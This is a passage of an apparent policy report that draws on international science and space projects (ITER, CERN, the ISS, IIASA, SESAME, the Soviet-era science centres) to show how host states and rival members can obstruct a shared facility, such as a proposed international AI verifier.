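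The hold probably delayed ITER by much less than four years, because repairs would have taken most of that time anyway. There is also no sign that France was seeking a political advantage. Europe pays the largest share of the cost and would lose the most from a delay. Still, the regulator, ASN, stopped the work by withholding a permission ITER needed. It did not have to sue anyone or search a building, so ITER's immunities did not help. If a host did the same to an AI verifier, a suspicious government would struggle to tell a genuine safety objection from an excuse.

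### The price of a site

Hosting ITER is also expensive. Besides its share of the construction cost, the host's side has to provide free land, roads for the largest components, enough electricity for pulses of up to 500 megawatts, and an international school. Austria and Jordan also provided the sites for IIASA and SESAME. Euratom is the only Member that may not withdraw from the ITER treaty. When the project ends, France takes over the radioactive machine, with a fund to pay for dismantling it.

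Europe and Japan both still wanted to host ITER. Canada had also offered a site, but it left the negotiations in December 2003. The remaining six parties split evenly. Russia and China supported the European site at Cadarache, in France, while the United States and South Korea supported Japan's at Rokkasho. Many Europeans suspected that Washington was punishing France for opposing the Iraq war. Both sites were technically acceptable, so more engineering studies could not settle the dispute.

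The deadlock lasted eighteen months. In late 2004 European ministers said they were prepared to build at Cadarache without Japan if necessary. The European Commission, which negotiated for Europe, attributes the settlement of June 2005 largely to an understanding between Europe and Japan on what the host and the non-host would each do and receive. The two sides settled these roles before formally deciding who would take which. In principle, this gives each side a reason to treat the non-host generously, since it might become the non-host itself. But by the spring of 2005 many people already expected Europe to be the host.

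Japan gained a lot by giving way. It received the director-general's post, part of Europe's construction work and the promise of extra staff jobs. It was due to pay about a tenth of the construction cost, but its industry could expect about a fifth of the work.

The largest cash item was the Broader Approach, joint research in Japan to which the two sides committed a total of €678 million. The money helped pay for JT-60SA, a large fusion machine at Naka that produced its first plasma in October 2023. Rokkasho, the losing site, got a fusion research centre with a supercomputer.

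Japan lost mostly contracts, jobs and prestige when it gave up the ITER site, and Europe could offer it more of each elsewhere. Rivals choosing a site for an AI verifier would also worry that the host might read their secrets or tamper with the machine. If the Chinese government feared this at an American site, giving Chinese companies the contract for the cooling system would not reassure it.

### CERN's two hosts

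CERN's main collider is a ring under the border between France and Switzerland. Each country controls some of the ground the ring passes through, so either could stop the machine. Since 2010, CERN has had a three-way agreement with them on radiation protection and safety, under which the national authorities take its operating needs into account.

CERN also depends heavily on the French electricity grid. In 2022, when Europe was short of energy, CERN shut down its accelerators for the winter two weeks early to save power. No threat from France was needed, and legal immunity could not protect CERN from the shortage.

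Most foreign scientists at CERN get their French or Swiss residence papers through their connection with the laboratory. When CERN's cooperation agreement with Russia ended in November 2024, people there on behalf of Russian institutes had to hand these papers back, though a scientist who moved to an institute in another country could stay. CERN's Council, where France and Switzerland have two of the 25 votes, decided to end the agreement, but people lost their residence rights because the hosts had linked those rights to a CERN affiliation.

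### Launch pads and control rooms

The International Space Station has no host state in orbit. Each Partner has jurisdiction over its own modules, so an American official has no more right to inspect a Russian module than a factory in Moscow. But everything aboard was launched from a site in some country. Under Article 20 of the Intergovernmental Agreement, published by Officiële bekendmakingen, each state agrees to let other Partners' goods travel quickly to and from a launch site, but only as far as its own laws permit.

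Russia launches its crews from Baikonur in Kazakhstan, which is not a party to the agreement. Russia rents the site for $115 million a year under a lease that runs to 2050. In March 2023 Kazakh authorities froze property of the Russian company that operates the ground equipment there, in a dispute over a debt of about $30 million. Flights to the station continued, but the freeze reminded Russia that Kazakhstan, as landlord, has power over the site.

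NASA was in a weaker position during the nine years it depended on the Soyuz. After the United States imposed sanctions over Crimea in 2014, Dmitry Rogozin, the Russian deputy prime minister responsible for space, suggested that it send its astronauts up by trampoline. Russia kept flying them, probably because it wanted the money and needed the American segment.

Roscosmos had less reason to hold back with OneWeb, a British satellite company. In March 2022 it refused to launch 36 OneWeb satellites already at Baikonur unless the British government sold its stake in the company. Britain refused. OneWeb switched to other rockets and wrote off its losses, and the satellites stayed at Baikonur. The episode shows that a contract may not be enough to get valuable equipment back from a rival's territory.

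A launch site can also fail by accident. On 27 November 2025, a service platform fell into the trench below the pad during the launch of the Soyuz that took the American Chris Williams and two cosmonauts to the station. Russia then had no other pad for sending people to the station, because it had retired the older one from which Yuri Gagarin flew. It also used the damaged pad to launch the cargo ships that bring the station's fuel. Roscosmos said it had the spare parts and planned to resume flights in the spring of 2026. Until the pad was repaired, new crews could reach the station only on American spacecraft. To keep its July 2026 promise to continue exchanging seats until 2030, Russia must keep that pad working or build another.

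The station, by contrast, has two control centres, one run by the United States in Houston and one run by Russia near Moscow. The agreement also makes the two countries responsible for the two main communications networks. In July 2023 a power cut in Houston interrupted NASA's contact with the station. Within about twenty minutes, NASA used the Russian system to tell the crew what had happened. Neither centre can fully replace the other, because each operates its own segment of the station. But if the partners had saved money by putting all communications in one place, the power cut might have left the crew out of contact.

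### Visas and inspectors

Visa refusals have disrupted even the United Nations, whose headquarters agreement with the United States is among the strongest. The United States promised in 1947 not to obstruct delegates travelling to New York, but it claims a right to keep people out on security grounds. In 1988 it refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, and the General Assembly moved its debate to Geneva to hear him.

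A later case involved arms control, which is closer to the subject of an AI agreement. In 2019 the UN Disarmament Commission did not formally open its annual session after Russia protested that the United States had not given its chief delegate a visa. The visa refusal and Russia's response to it prevented every other country from holding the formal session. An organisation can move a debate to another venue, as the General Assembly did, but it would have far more trouble moving a secure computer centre.

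A government under inspection can also apply pressure by rejecting individual inspectors. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its approval of several experienced inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Its inspection agreement gave it the right to do this, so it did not have to expel the agency or openly break the agreement. The agency protested that it had lost some of its best experts on uranium enrichment.

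### A neutral host or two sites?

Rivals can put an AI verifier in a third country so that neither of them controls the site, but the host's neutrality depends on what the rivals believe, and they can change their minds. Switzerland adopted the European Union's sanctions after Russia invaded Ukraine, and by August 2022 Russia's foreign ministry was saying that Switzerland was no longer neutral. A verifier in Geneva would have kept its legal immunities, but Russia might have stopped trusting its results.

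Russia and China could also point to Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to governments around the world. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought it in 1970 and rigged many of its machines so they could read customers' messages. Buyers had trusted the company partly because it was Swiss. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found in 2020 that Swiss intelligence had known about the operation since 1993.

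A small host would probably have less interest than Washington or Beijing in reading the evidence. But it would have to resist pressure from both, and it might rely on one of them for chips, trade or military protection. The leverage would then pass to whichever rival the host depended on more.

The other possibility is to build two identical sites, one in each rival's territory. If each site processed both countries' records, neither government could end the checking by closing its own. Engineers could also compare the results. With the same model, the same inputs and carefully controlled settings, the two machines should give the same answer, and a difference would suggest a fault or tampering. But each government would then host a machine that processes its rival's secrets. The treaty could make the building inviolable, but the rival would still want sealed hardware and encryption that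 protected its secrets even if the host's soldiers forced their way in.

The governments could avoid this by having each site read only the records of its host country. No secrets would cross the border, but each government would host its own inspection. It could delay a foreign engineer's visa, claim an electrical fault on the day of a test it wanted to avoid, or reject the most capable inspectors, as Iran did. The other government could retaliate at its own site, which might deter small obstructions. Retaliation would be a poor deterrent against a government with something serious to hide, because that government would gain more from stopping the checks at home than it lost by missing the results from abroad.

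## How did a US–Soviet research institute survive the Cold War?

Half a century ago, the United States and the Soviet Union chose a neutral site near Vienna for their joint research institute, IIASA. The institute specializes in systems analysis, which uses mathematical models to study how the parts of something large, such as an energy supply or a forest, affect one another. In 1982 the US government withdrew its support and the Soviet government nearly did the same, but both countries remained members, and the United States and Russia still belong today.

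### A deal shaped by East Germany

President Lyndon Johnson approved the idea for the institute in 1966 as part of "bridge-building", a policy meant to soften the Soviet bloc through contact. His first negotiator was McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser. The Soviet negotiator was Jermen Gvishiani, a senior science official and the son-in-law of the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin. *Scientific Cooperation as a Bridge Across the Cold War Divide* (McDonald, 1998) is the fullest account and relies mostly on American documents. McDonald judges IIASA a success, though he had some reason to, since he worked there.

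The hardest problem was East Germany, which Washington did not recognise and Moscow wanted to include as an equal. In June 1968 the Soviet, Polish and East German delegates pulled out of a planning meeting in England at the last moment. The negotiators got round this by making academies and similar bodies, rather than governments, the institute's members. An East German academy could then sign the same charter as an American one without either government recognising the other. This also kept the Soviet foreign ministry largely out of the talks. But governments still paid most of the dues, and the negotiators had clear channels to those governments.

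Neutrality was only one reason for choosing Austria. In 1969 Bundy and Gvishiani had agreed orally on Britain. Moscow later pressed for Vienna because it was neutral, close and cheap, and had few strikes. The Americans worried that good Western researchers would not want to go there. Austria won partly because it offered more money. Another reason was that France, the last rival, would grant tax and customs privileges only through a treaty between governments, and neither the United States nor West Germany would sign one that involved East Germany.

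Equal dues gave the superpowers equal standing. In 1970, negotiators planned a budget of $3 million, with each superpower paying a third and the other members splitting the rest equally. Poland and East Germany would have paid less under a formula based on wealth, but they preferred the simpler one. But according to a 1986 cable from the US embassy in Vienna, held in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *(International Institute for Applied System Analysis) IIASA* folder, each superpower was to pay a quarter from the start. The cable also puts American dues in 1973 at $1 million, which better fits a third of the planned budget. Each superpower's share probably fell as more countries joined.

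The two sides also divided the top posts. The Soviets wanted a strong council and national hiring quotas, while the Americans wanted a director who could hire freely. They had an unwritten understanding that a Soviet would chair the council and an American would run the institute. Gvishiani was still chairman in 1986, and every director until then had been American except for one Canadian, whom the US National Academy of Sciences had nominated.

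Under the charter, as McDonald describes it, two-thirds of the researchers had to come from member countries, and each member could have at least one researcher chosen from its own nominees. The director decided the rest. In practice, the first director, Howard Raiffa of Harvard, could initially recruit Soviet researchers only from lists that Moscow supplied, though he could reject everyone on a list and wait for more names. The restriction to Moscow's lists had gone by the end of his three-year term.

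A draft of October 1971 gave each bloc an effective veto by requiring the support of three-quarters of the founding members. Nine of the twelve founders had to agree, so neither the East, with five members, nor the West, with seven including Japan, could reach the threshold alone. The council has since made nearly all its decisions by consensus.

The founders limited the institute to civil problems, and it did no confidential research, partly so that spies would find nothing worth stealing. The council was so cautious that in 1974 it rejected a summer exercise on the economics of deep-sea mining because governments were then negotiating the law of the sea.

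### A model for dividing up the cuts

Twenty years later, governments were using an IIASA computer model to negotiate a treaty. Sulphur dioxide from power stations turns into acid in the air and can fall in another country hundreds of kilometres away. In 1985, 21 countries promised to cut their sulphur emissions, or the amount crossing their borders, by at least 30 per cent from 1980 levels by 1993. They did this without an integrated model, as *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe* points out. A flat percentage is easy to agree on, but it ignores how the harm from a tonne of sulphur and the cost of removing it vary from place to place.

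IIASA had developed its Regional Acidification Information and Simulation model, RAINS, by then. According to the book chapter *Acid Rain*, it had three linked parts, which covered the production of pollution, its movement through the air and its effects on the environment. An official could choose a country's future energy use and pollution controls and see what damage would follow. The central calculation is simple:

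$$d_j = b_j + \sum_i t_{ij}\,e_i$$

Here $e_i$ is the amount of sulphur that country $i$ emits, and $t_{ij}$ is the fraction of it that lands on square $j$ of a grid over Europe. Summing $t_{ij}e_i$ over all countries and adding a background amount $b_j$ gives $d_j$, the total that falls on the square. Users could also run the model in reverse, setting a limit for each square and having the computer search for the cheapest combination of national cuts that would meet it.

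The limits were based on critical loads, the amounts of acid that soils and lakes can absorb without lasting harm. Meeting them everywhere was too expensive, so the negotiators considered closing only 60 per cent of the gap between the 1980 level and the critical load. If a square received 5 grams of sulphur per square metre in 1980 and could tolerate 1, the gap was 4 and the target would be $5 - 0.6 \times 4 = 2.6$ grams.

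Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare give the results for the main options, along with the treaty that governments signed in Oslo in 1994.

| Option | Cut in emissions from 1980 | Annual cost (billion Deutschmarks) | Area of ecosystems protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries' existing plans | 29% | 15 | 78% |
| Same 60% cut for everyone | 58% | 34 | 86% |
| Closing 60% of the gap | 59% | 26 | 93% |
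| Best available technology | 83% | 82 | 97% |
| Treaty as signed | 53% | 29 | 90% |

Closing the gap would have cost 8 billion marks a year less than the flat cut and left half as much land unprotected, for almost the same total reduction. Using the best available technology would have protected another 4 per cent of the area but more than tripled the cost. The treaty cost more than closing the gap would have and protected less land, so governments evidently used the model as a starting point for bargaining.

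### Why governments accepted its numbers

The MIT OpenCourseWare slides follow a 1999 study by Tuinstra, Hordijk and Amann. The study credits trust in the institutions that did the modelling, close collaboration between modellers and officials, data from the countries themselves and three different models. Hordijk had led IIASA's acid-rain project, so this is partly an insider's explanation, though a plausible one.

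Each government supplied the figures on its own energy use and emissions, so one that disliked a result could not easily blame foreign data. A government could have skewed its figures in its own favour, but the European monitoring programme provided some check by measuring sulphur in air and rain. The programme had modelling centres in both Oslo and Moscow.

Governments could also run RAINS themselves. By the late 1990s about 900 copies had gone to governments, companies, universities and environmental groups in more than 50 countries, according to IIASA's *The RAINS Model*. A ministry that suspected a hidden bias could change an assumption and see how the results changed. The two other models came from research groups in Stockholm and London. When all three models gave similar answers, the result was hard to dismiss as one team's mistake, although they relied on much the same national data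 and would have shared any errors in it.

RAINS is probably the closest precedent for an analytic tool that rivals share, but it falls short in important ways. IIASA developed it during the Cold War, but it became central to a treaty only in 1994, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. The United States did not sign that treaty, and Russia signed but never ratified it. The model calculated what each country should do, not whether any country had complied. It also used no secret data, so IIASA could win trust by making the whole model freely available.

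The Swedish environmental institute IVL reports that most countries in the region have cut sulphur dioxide emissions by more than 90 per cent since the peak years of 1980–1990. RAINS was only partly responsible, since the collapse of heavy industry in Eastern Europe and the switch from coal to gas also reduced emissions. IIASA is still the treaty system's official modelling centre and now uses RAINS's successor, GAINS, according to IIASA's *Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution*.

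### Washington pulls out

Raiffa assumed some of his staff worked for intelligence agencies, but he tolerated them and never locked his office. McDonald thinks the suspected Soviet agents were mostly there to watch their own colleagues. But in 1981 a British magazine accused Arkady Belozerov, the Soviet official in charge of IIASA's external relations, of spying on North Sea oil exploration. Belozerov denied it, resigned at once and went home.

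The Reagan administration was already turning against the institute. The National Science Foundation paid the American dues. Its director's memorandum of 7 October, *U.S. Withdrawal from IIASA* (1981), gave tight budgets and other priorities as the reasons for ending support. But it also mentioned a classified memorandum on leaving IIASA that Reagan's national security adviser had written three weeks earlier, so money was not the only concern.

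Reagan gave more reasons in a March 1982 letter to the Austrian chancellor, Bruno Kreisky (Ronald Reagan Presidential Library, *International Institute for Applied System Analysis* folder). He complained that the Soviet bloc used IIASA to reach Western scientists, techniques and data banks without offering anything comparable in return, and he cited the espionage case and the repression in Poland. The National Academy of Sciences had reviewed classified documents and still wanted to stay, but after the White House confirmed its decision, the Academy gave notice that it would leave at the end of the year.

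The American member was an academy, not the government, so another American body could replace it. Raiffa approached the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a private learned society near Boston, which became the American member on 1 January 1983. It raised $1.15 million that year, 57 per cent of the American dues. Moscow paid $1.92 million, the same amount it had owed the year before, although it could have argued that equal dues no longer applied.

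Moscow decided to leave the institute in 1982. Gvishiani got Communist Party officials to lobby his superior, Guri Marchuk, who then persuaded Yuri Andropov, soon to be the Soviet leader, to reverse the decision. Britain's Royal Society did leave, and the body that offered to replace it could not find the money.

American officials went on arguing about the risk. In 1986 the State Department drafted a letter warning that Soviet researchers might use IIASA to gain access to American supercomputers, and that the way the institute was organised made this impossible to prevent. The embassy in Vienna was less worried, reporting that IIASA's main computer was ten years old and that East European countries had similar machines elsewhere. Much of the embassy's information came from IIASA's own managers, who wanted American funding back.

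Congress included $500,000 for IIASA projects in the 1986 budget, but the National Security Council rejected the first proposal in March 1987. The administration later approved smaller projects after reviews that each took more than a year. By 1987 the American member organization was paying about half of what it owed, and most East European members had cut their hard-currency payments in proportion. IIASA revised its dues that year to match what members were paying.

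George H. W. Bush decided to support IIASA again in December 1989, weeks after the Berlin Wall fell. He needed research on climate change, and an interagency meeting had found no remaining security reason to stay out.

### Both still members

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine put the institute under pressure again. ALLEA, the European federation of academies, suspended the Russian Academy of Sciences. But IIASA's director general signed a letter in *Nature* defending scientific ties, according to IIASA's *Pleas for peace*. In June 2026 IIASA still listed the Russian academy as a member, with a representative on its council. It also listed the US National Science Foundation and Ukraine's academy. These listings do not show whether each member pays in full or how active it is.

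IIASA (2026) says that China is raising its contribution starting in 2026. The old suspicions persist. In September 2025 an IIASA researcher faced accusations of links to a Russian fund under EU sanctions, according to TRT World's *Austria faces fresh Russian espionage claims after government promises law change* (2025). IIASA investigated the claims internally.

### Good design or low stakes?

The change of American member in 1983 is the best argument for the design. If the US government had been the member, its withdrawal would have ended American membership. McDonald also thinks having many members helped, since an institute with only two would have been much less likely to survive losing White House support. But Britain left despite the design, and the Soviet Union stayed because Gvishiani knew whom to ask.

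Low stakes made all this easier. Each superpower paid about $2 million a year in the early 1980s, and neither depended on the institute for anything vital. But low stakes cannot fully explain why the institute survived, because they also made it easy to leave. The United States lost little by quitting IIASA, whereas the space station partners need each other's modules.

The design probably worked only because so little was at stake. A private academy could stand in for the US government because membership required only money and scientists. The academy could not have handed over secret government records or licensed the export of controlled equipment. Congress had rejected the administration's complaints about cost, reciprocity and the quality of the research. When the administration added national security concerns, Congress questioned the evidence but left the decision to the president.

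## How do Israel, Iran and their neighbours share a synchrotron?

Israel and Iran have fought a war while both were members of SESAME, the research centre in Jordan, whereas the superpowers behind IIASA never fought each other directly. The other members of SESAME are Cyprus, Egypt, Jordan, Pakistan, the Palestinian Authority and Turkey. Iran and Pakistan do not recognise Israel, Turkey does not recognise Cyprus, and Iran broke off relations with Egypt in 1979.

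Two small accelerators feed electrons into the synchrotron, a ring 133 metres in circumference. The electrons give off a narrow beam of light wherever magnets bend their path. Pipes called beamlines carry this light to separate stations, where researchers aim it at their samples, so a chemist can test battery materials while an archaeologist looks inside ancient glass. SESAME opened in May 2017 and received its first users in July 2018.

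### Seats and votes

In *From dreams to beams* (2023), the Israeli physicist Eliezer Rabinovici, a founder of SESAME, recalls that he and the other founders copied much of its statutes from CERN's. Each member has one vote, regardless of how much it pays. The *Statutes of the International Centre for Synchrotron-Light for Experimental Science and Applications*, available from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, give a ninth vote to a representative of UNESCO, the United Nations' education, science and culture agency.

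The Council needs a two-thirds majority to approve the budget, appoint a director or admit a member, which means six votes if all eight members and UNESCO take part. Egypt, Iran, Jordan, Pakistan, the Palestinians and Turkey could pass a budget that Israel, Cyprus and UNESCO all opposed. Those six could also amend the statutes, which requires three-quarters of the eight members. Israel joined without the veto that every ITER Member has over the largest decisions. Its main protection, which Iran shares, is the rule on expulsion. A member can be expelled only if it fails to meet its obligations and all the other members agree.

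UNESCO also solved the problem of Iran not recognising Israel. A government joins SESAME by sending its acceptance to UNESCO's director-general, so the two countries never had to sign anything with each other. CERN's founders had used UNESCO in a similar way in the 1950s. SESAME's members are governments, whereas IIASA avoided the problem of recognition by admitting academies.

Members still disagreed over what to call the Palestinian member, which the statutes list as the "PLO for the benefit of the Palestinian Authority". After the UN General Assembly upgraded the Palestinians' status in 2012, they asked to appear as the "State of Palestine", and Israel threatened to walk out. SESAME's Jordanian director, Khaled Toukan, told Laub (2017), in *Despite conflicts, Mideast research center to launch in fall*, that Arab members persuaded the Palestinians to wait.

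Jordan, which had diplomatic relations with every party, beat five other countries to host the synchrotron. The Council elects its president and has chosen a former director-general of CERN each time, first Herwig Schopper, then Chris Llewellyn Smith and now Rolf Heuer. This spares the members a quarrel over which of their countries should provide the president.

Nineteen observers also attend, including the United States, Russia, China, the European Union and CERN. They cannot vote, but they may propose agenda items, and their nationals may work at SESAME, according to a 2014 EU document on EU Monitor.

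### Who paid for it

The project began in 1997, when a Berlin synchrotron called BESSY I was due to close and Germany agreed to give it away if someone else paid to dismantle and ship it. The planners came to doubt that a rebuilt old machine would attract good scientists, so in 2004 they decided to build a new ring and use the German parts only for the accelerators that feed it.

SESAME did not have the money to build a new ring. Llewellyn Smith explains in *We cannot let diplomatic conflicts stop scientists from working together* (The National, 2026) that its members had joined without expecting to pay for construction. When he took over in 2008, SESAME had a design and an empty building. Rabinovici asked Israel's finance ministry for $5 million, and it agreed on condition that others paid too. Iran, Jordan and Turkey made the same pledge in 2012, which encouraged outside donors.

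The table gives the main contributions. Most figures come from Lausi, Gillies and Heuer (2025), in *SESAME*, and the imaging beamline's cost comes from a SESAME news item reprinted with *President of the Federal Republic of Germany visits SESAME laboratory* (2026).

| Contributor | Contribution | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Parts of BESSY I | Accelerators that feed the ring |
| Israel, Jordan and Turkey | $5 million each | Construction |
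| Iran | $5 million, pledged but unpaid | Construction |
| European Union, through CERN | €5 million | Magnets for the ring |
| Italy | €1 million | Cavities that accelerate the electrons |
| European Union, through Jordan | 5 million Jordanian dinars (about $7 million) | Solar power plant |
| European Union | €6 million | Beamline for three-dimensional X-ray imaging |

CERN did more than pass on the EU's money. Its engineers worked with SESAME's to design the magnets, and they bought the components.

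SESAME's annual budget is $6.6 million, about a fourteenth of what NASA paid for its last seat on a Soyuz. Even so, Llewellyn Smith says the members usually pay only part of it, because several have small science budgets. He credits the solar plant with keeping SESAME open. The plant saved $22.6 million in about seven years, an average of roughly half of today's budget each year.

Iran has the largest known debt to SESAME. It owes $10.5 million in regular dues and the $5 million it pledged, together more than twice SESAME's annual budget. Rabinovici reports that Iran accepts the commitment but says sanctions prevent it from paying. Llewellyn Smith, who had the job of raising the money, also blames sanctions, which is some evidence that Iran isn't just using them as an excuse.

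Under the statutes, a member loses its vote when it owes more than one year's dues, and loses its membership after paying nothing for four years in a row. The Council can waive both penalties if the cause is beyond the member's control. Iran owes more than the whole organisation's annual budget, so it could have kept its vote only through such a waiver. The waiver clause may have done more than any other to keep Iran in, since without it American sanctions could have ended Iran's membership even if no member wanted Iran to leave.

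The United States is an observer, but the sanctions it leads have cost SESAME far more than it has given. Times Higher Education's *Open, SESAME* put the American contribution at $500,000. In January 2022 the United States allowed a way round the sanctions for Iran's United Nations dues, approving South Korea's payment of about $18 million from frozen Iranian funds.

### Who gets beam time

Researchers apply for time on a beamline, usually in one of two calls a year. SESAME's *General Information* advises them to discuss the experiment with the beamline's staff first. Four panels of international experts then judge the proposals, one each for chemistry, materials and physics, the life sciences, and archaeology. Lausi and colleagues count 1,038 proposals from 45 countries in eight years, and the head of the review committee told them that 50 to 60 per cent generally get time. Because Turkey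 paid for the newest beamline, part of the time on it is reserved for Turkish users.

By July 2026 SESAME had 2,315 registered users, 1,893 of whom worked in the member countries. That total does not show how many were Israeli or Iranian, or how many had visited. A presentation published by DESY (2019), the German accelerator centre, gives a breakdown for one early round on the infrared beamline.

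| Member | Proposals submitted | Proposals selected |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 4 | 2 |
| Pakistan | 4 | 0 |
| Iran | 3 | 1 |
| Cyprus | 2 | 2 |
| Jordan | 2 | 1 |
| Palestinian Authority | 1 | 0 |
| Israel | 0 | 0 |
| Turkey | 0 | 0 |

These numbers are too small to show whether the panels favour anyone, but Iranians were winning time on the machine even though their government had not paid for it.

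Each beamline runs its own experiment, so a team can win beam time without working with a rival. Some teams do cross borders, such as one that studied ancient glass with users from Italy, Jordan, the Palestinian territories, Switzerland and Turkey, but it included no Israelis or Iranians. Semën Gorfman, a materials scientist at Tel Aviv University, told Horizons for *Can research bring peace to the Middle East* (2024) that he had shared the guest house with an Iranian researcher and enjoyed working with an Egyptian member of staff. But most of the staff live in Amman and take the bus home at 4 p.m., so visitors see less of them.

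Palestinians face more obstacles, even though Nablus is only a morning's journey from SESAME. When reporters for DW's *SESAME Field Trip* visited Palestinian universities, some scientists felt they could not work with Israelis while the political situation lasted. Several of the universities also admitted that they lagged behind international standards, which makes it harder to win beam time in open competition.

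For Israelis and Iranians, SESAME seems to be mainly a shared building, though they do meet there.

### The killings of 2010

In January 2010 a motorcycle bomb killed the Iranian physicist Masoud Alimohammadi outside his home in Tehran, days after he had attended a SESAME Council meeting in Jordan. Iran blamed Israel and the United States. That November another bomb killed Majid Shahriari, a nuclear scientist who had also represented Iran at SESAME.

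The Council met again about six months after the first killing, according to Laub. This was apparently the Cairo meeting under way on 31 May, when Israeli commandos boarded a Turkish ship carrying aid to Gaza and nine Turkish activists died. Llewellyn Smith, then president, considers the incident the most serious political threat SESAME has faced, and says "wise words from the Turkish delegate" calmed the meeting.

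Although Iran had good reasons to leave the project after 2010, it pledged $5 million in March 2012, the same amount as Israel. Iran never managed to pay, but making the pledge in an agreement that also named Israel is stronger evidence of commitment than a speech about peace.

### Gaza and the war with Iran

Gorfman cancelled his fourth trip to SESAME, which he had planned for 8 October 2023, the day after Hamas attacked Israel. More than a year later, he still doubted that he could persuade his students to go. Horizons approached nine scientists from Iran, Egypt and the Palestinian territories, and none would give their views publicly. Some were uncomfortable talking about peace during the bombing. The Turkish physicist Serdar Altın did visit SESAME in 2024, and said funding was a bigger problem for the region's science than politics.

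In June 2025 Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites. Israel's ambassador to France said his country had killed at least 14 Iranian nuclear scientists, the Bosnian newspaper Avaz reported in *Izraelci su ubili najmanje 14 naučnika iz iranskog nuklearnog programa*. An Iranian missile wrecked laboratories at the Weizmann Institute, Israel's best-known research centre. In late March 2026, American and Israeli air strikes put the Pasteur Institute of Iran, a public health laboratory, out of action, according to *Scholars urge ‘full restoration’ of Pasteur Institute of Iran* in the Tehran Times.

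The Council kept meeting through all this, about twice a year, as before. It held its 42nd meeting in Barcelona in July 2023. Elettra, an Italian synchrotron centre, hosted the 44th in Trieste in May 2024, and ESRF, the European synchrotron, hosted the 48th in Grenoble on 19 and 20 May 2026, while Washington and Tehran were still negotiating an end to the war. Neither Elettra (2024) nor ESRF (2026) lists the delegations that came, so Israel or Iran may have been absent. The Council met in Barcelona before the Gaza war began, so the wars cannot be the only reason for meeting in Europe, but a European city is presumably easier for both delegations to reach.

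All eight members were still listed in May 2026. Pakistan is the most likely to leave. Lausi and colleagues say in a footnote that it has "indicated its inclination to leave", but they don't give a reason. A withdrawal takes effect at the end of the financial year after the one in which a member gives notice, so a country can remain listed long after deciding to leave. Bahrain, a member in SESAME's early years, has already left.

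Recruiting neighbours has been difficult too. Jordan's delegate, Kamal Araj, told Times Higher Education that other Arab governments use Israel's membership as a pretext for staying out. Iraq is a partial exception, although its parliament made contact with Israel a crime in 2022. In July 2023 the Council unanimously admitted Iraq as an associate member, a step towards full membership, according to CERN Courier's *Iraq to join SESAME as associate member* (2023).

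Research also continued. SESAME had 1,538 registered users when its members approved a plan for 2024–2028, and about 50% more by July 2026. Its Turkish-funded beamline opened in December 2025, as Petra reported in *Prince Hassan opens x-ray photoelectron spectroscopy line at SESAME Centre in Allan* (2025). The next round of beam time seems to have been delayed by three months. SESAME had planned it for October 2026, according to Ankara University's *SESAME call for proposals announcement* (2025), but the call that closed in September 2026 offered time from January 2027. SESAME gave no reason for the change, which may have been unrelated to the war.

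### Has SESAME built trust?

Rabinovici credits SESAME's progress to "the trust built between us over many years", in an interview quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli physicist named as VP of Jordanian science institute*. Two episodes from the Council's history give his claim some support. A Turkish delegate calmed a meeting he could have broken up, and Arab members talked the Palestinians out of a demand that might have driven Israel away. But both stories come from people who led the project, and they concern a few dozen delegates who have known each other for years.

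Gorfman is more sceptical, calling SESAME "a drop in the ocean" for peacebuilding. He meets people from all over the world at similar centres in France, Germany and Italy, and he has worked with Iranian colleagues in his research groups for years. If his experience is typical, SESAME adds less contact between Israelis and Iranians than its supporters suggest. It probably matters more to Jordanians, Palestinians and others who have trouble getting visas or money to travel to Europe. Nobody seems to have tested the claim by surveying users before and after their visits.

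SESAME's members also need very little trust in one another. Its statutes forbid secret research and require it to publish its results or make them generally available, so no member has to let a rival handle its secrets, as it would have to with a shared AI verifier. Outside experts choose the experiments. Members pay modest dues or none, and a government that left would deprive its rivals of almost nothing.

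Outside support made it even easier for members to stay. Europeans donated much of the equipment, paid for the solar plant and provided every president of the Council. Germany announced in November 2025 that it would apply for associate membership. Toukan told Laub that SESAME had come close to collapse several times, and he thought the chronic lack of money was perhaps a greater danger than the political disputes. SESAME has since outlasted two wars between its members and their neighbours, but it still cannot collect its full budget.

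## What became of the science centres for Soviet weapons scientists?

The science centres in Moscow and Kyiv were better funded than SESAME, which has never had enough money, because foreign governments paid for them. Russia left the Moscow centre anyway, and the centre had to move abroad.

The Soviet Union had several hundred institutes working on missiles and on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The centres estimated that 30,000 to 75,000 senior weapons scientists worked in these institutes when the country collapsed. Many then lost their government work or had their pay cut. According to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, state funding for Russian science fell by 75 per cent between 1991 and 1994. Western governments worried that scientists who could not feed their families would sell their skills to Iran, Iraq or North Korea.

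On 17 February 1992 the US secretary of state, James Baker, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, announced a centre that would pay Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research (Arms Control Wonk, 2010). The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia signed an agreement that November to set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow. A year later the United States, Canada, Sweden and Ukraine agreed on a sister centre in Kyiv, the Science and Technology Center in Ukraine (STCU).

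Grants could reduce the temptation to sell secrets, but they could not stop a determined spy. The National Academies pointed out in 1996 that a scientist could do harm without emigrating, and that one or two people like Klaus Fuchs, who gave American bomb secrets to the Soviet Union, could be enough. According to American officials cited in GAO's *Biological Weapons*, Iran and other countries had tried harder from 1997 to obtain expertise and materials from former Soviet biological weapons institutes.

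### From proposal to bank account

According to GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a team applying to a centre for funding sent its proposal through its institute to its own government, which had to approve it and certify that the senior members had weapons expertise. The centre's staff then checked that the proposal was complete and forwarded it to the funders, who reviewed it separately.

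American officials reviewed about 1,000 proposals a year. They rejected projects at institutes that worked with Iran in sensitive fields, asked outside scientists to judge the quality of the research, and checked for military uses. They turned down a proposal for a rocket designed to launch several satellites at once because it could also have launched several warheads. They also wanted senior weapons scientists to make up at least half of each team. Before the Moscow centre's governing board met in March 2001, they considered 148 proposals, found 92 acceptable and funded 31.

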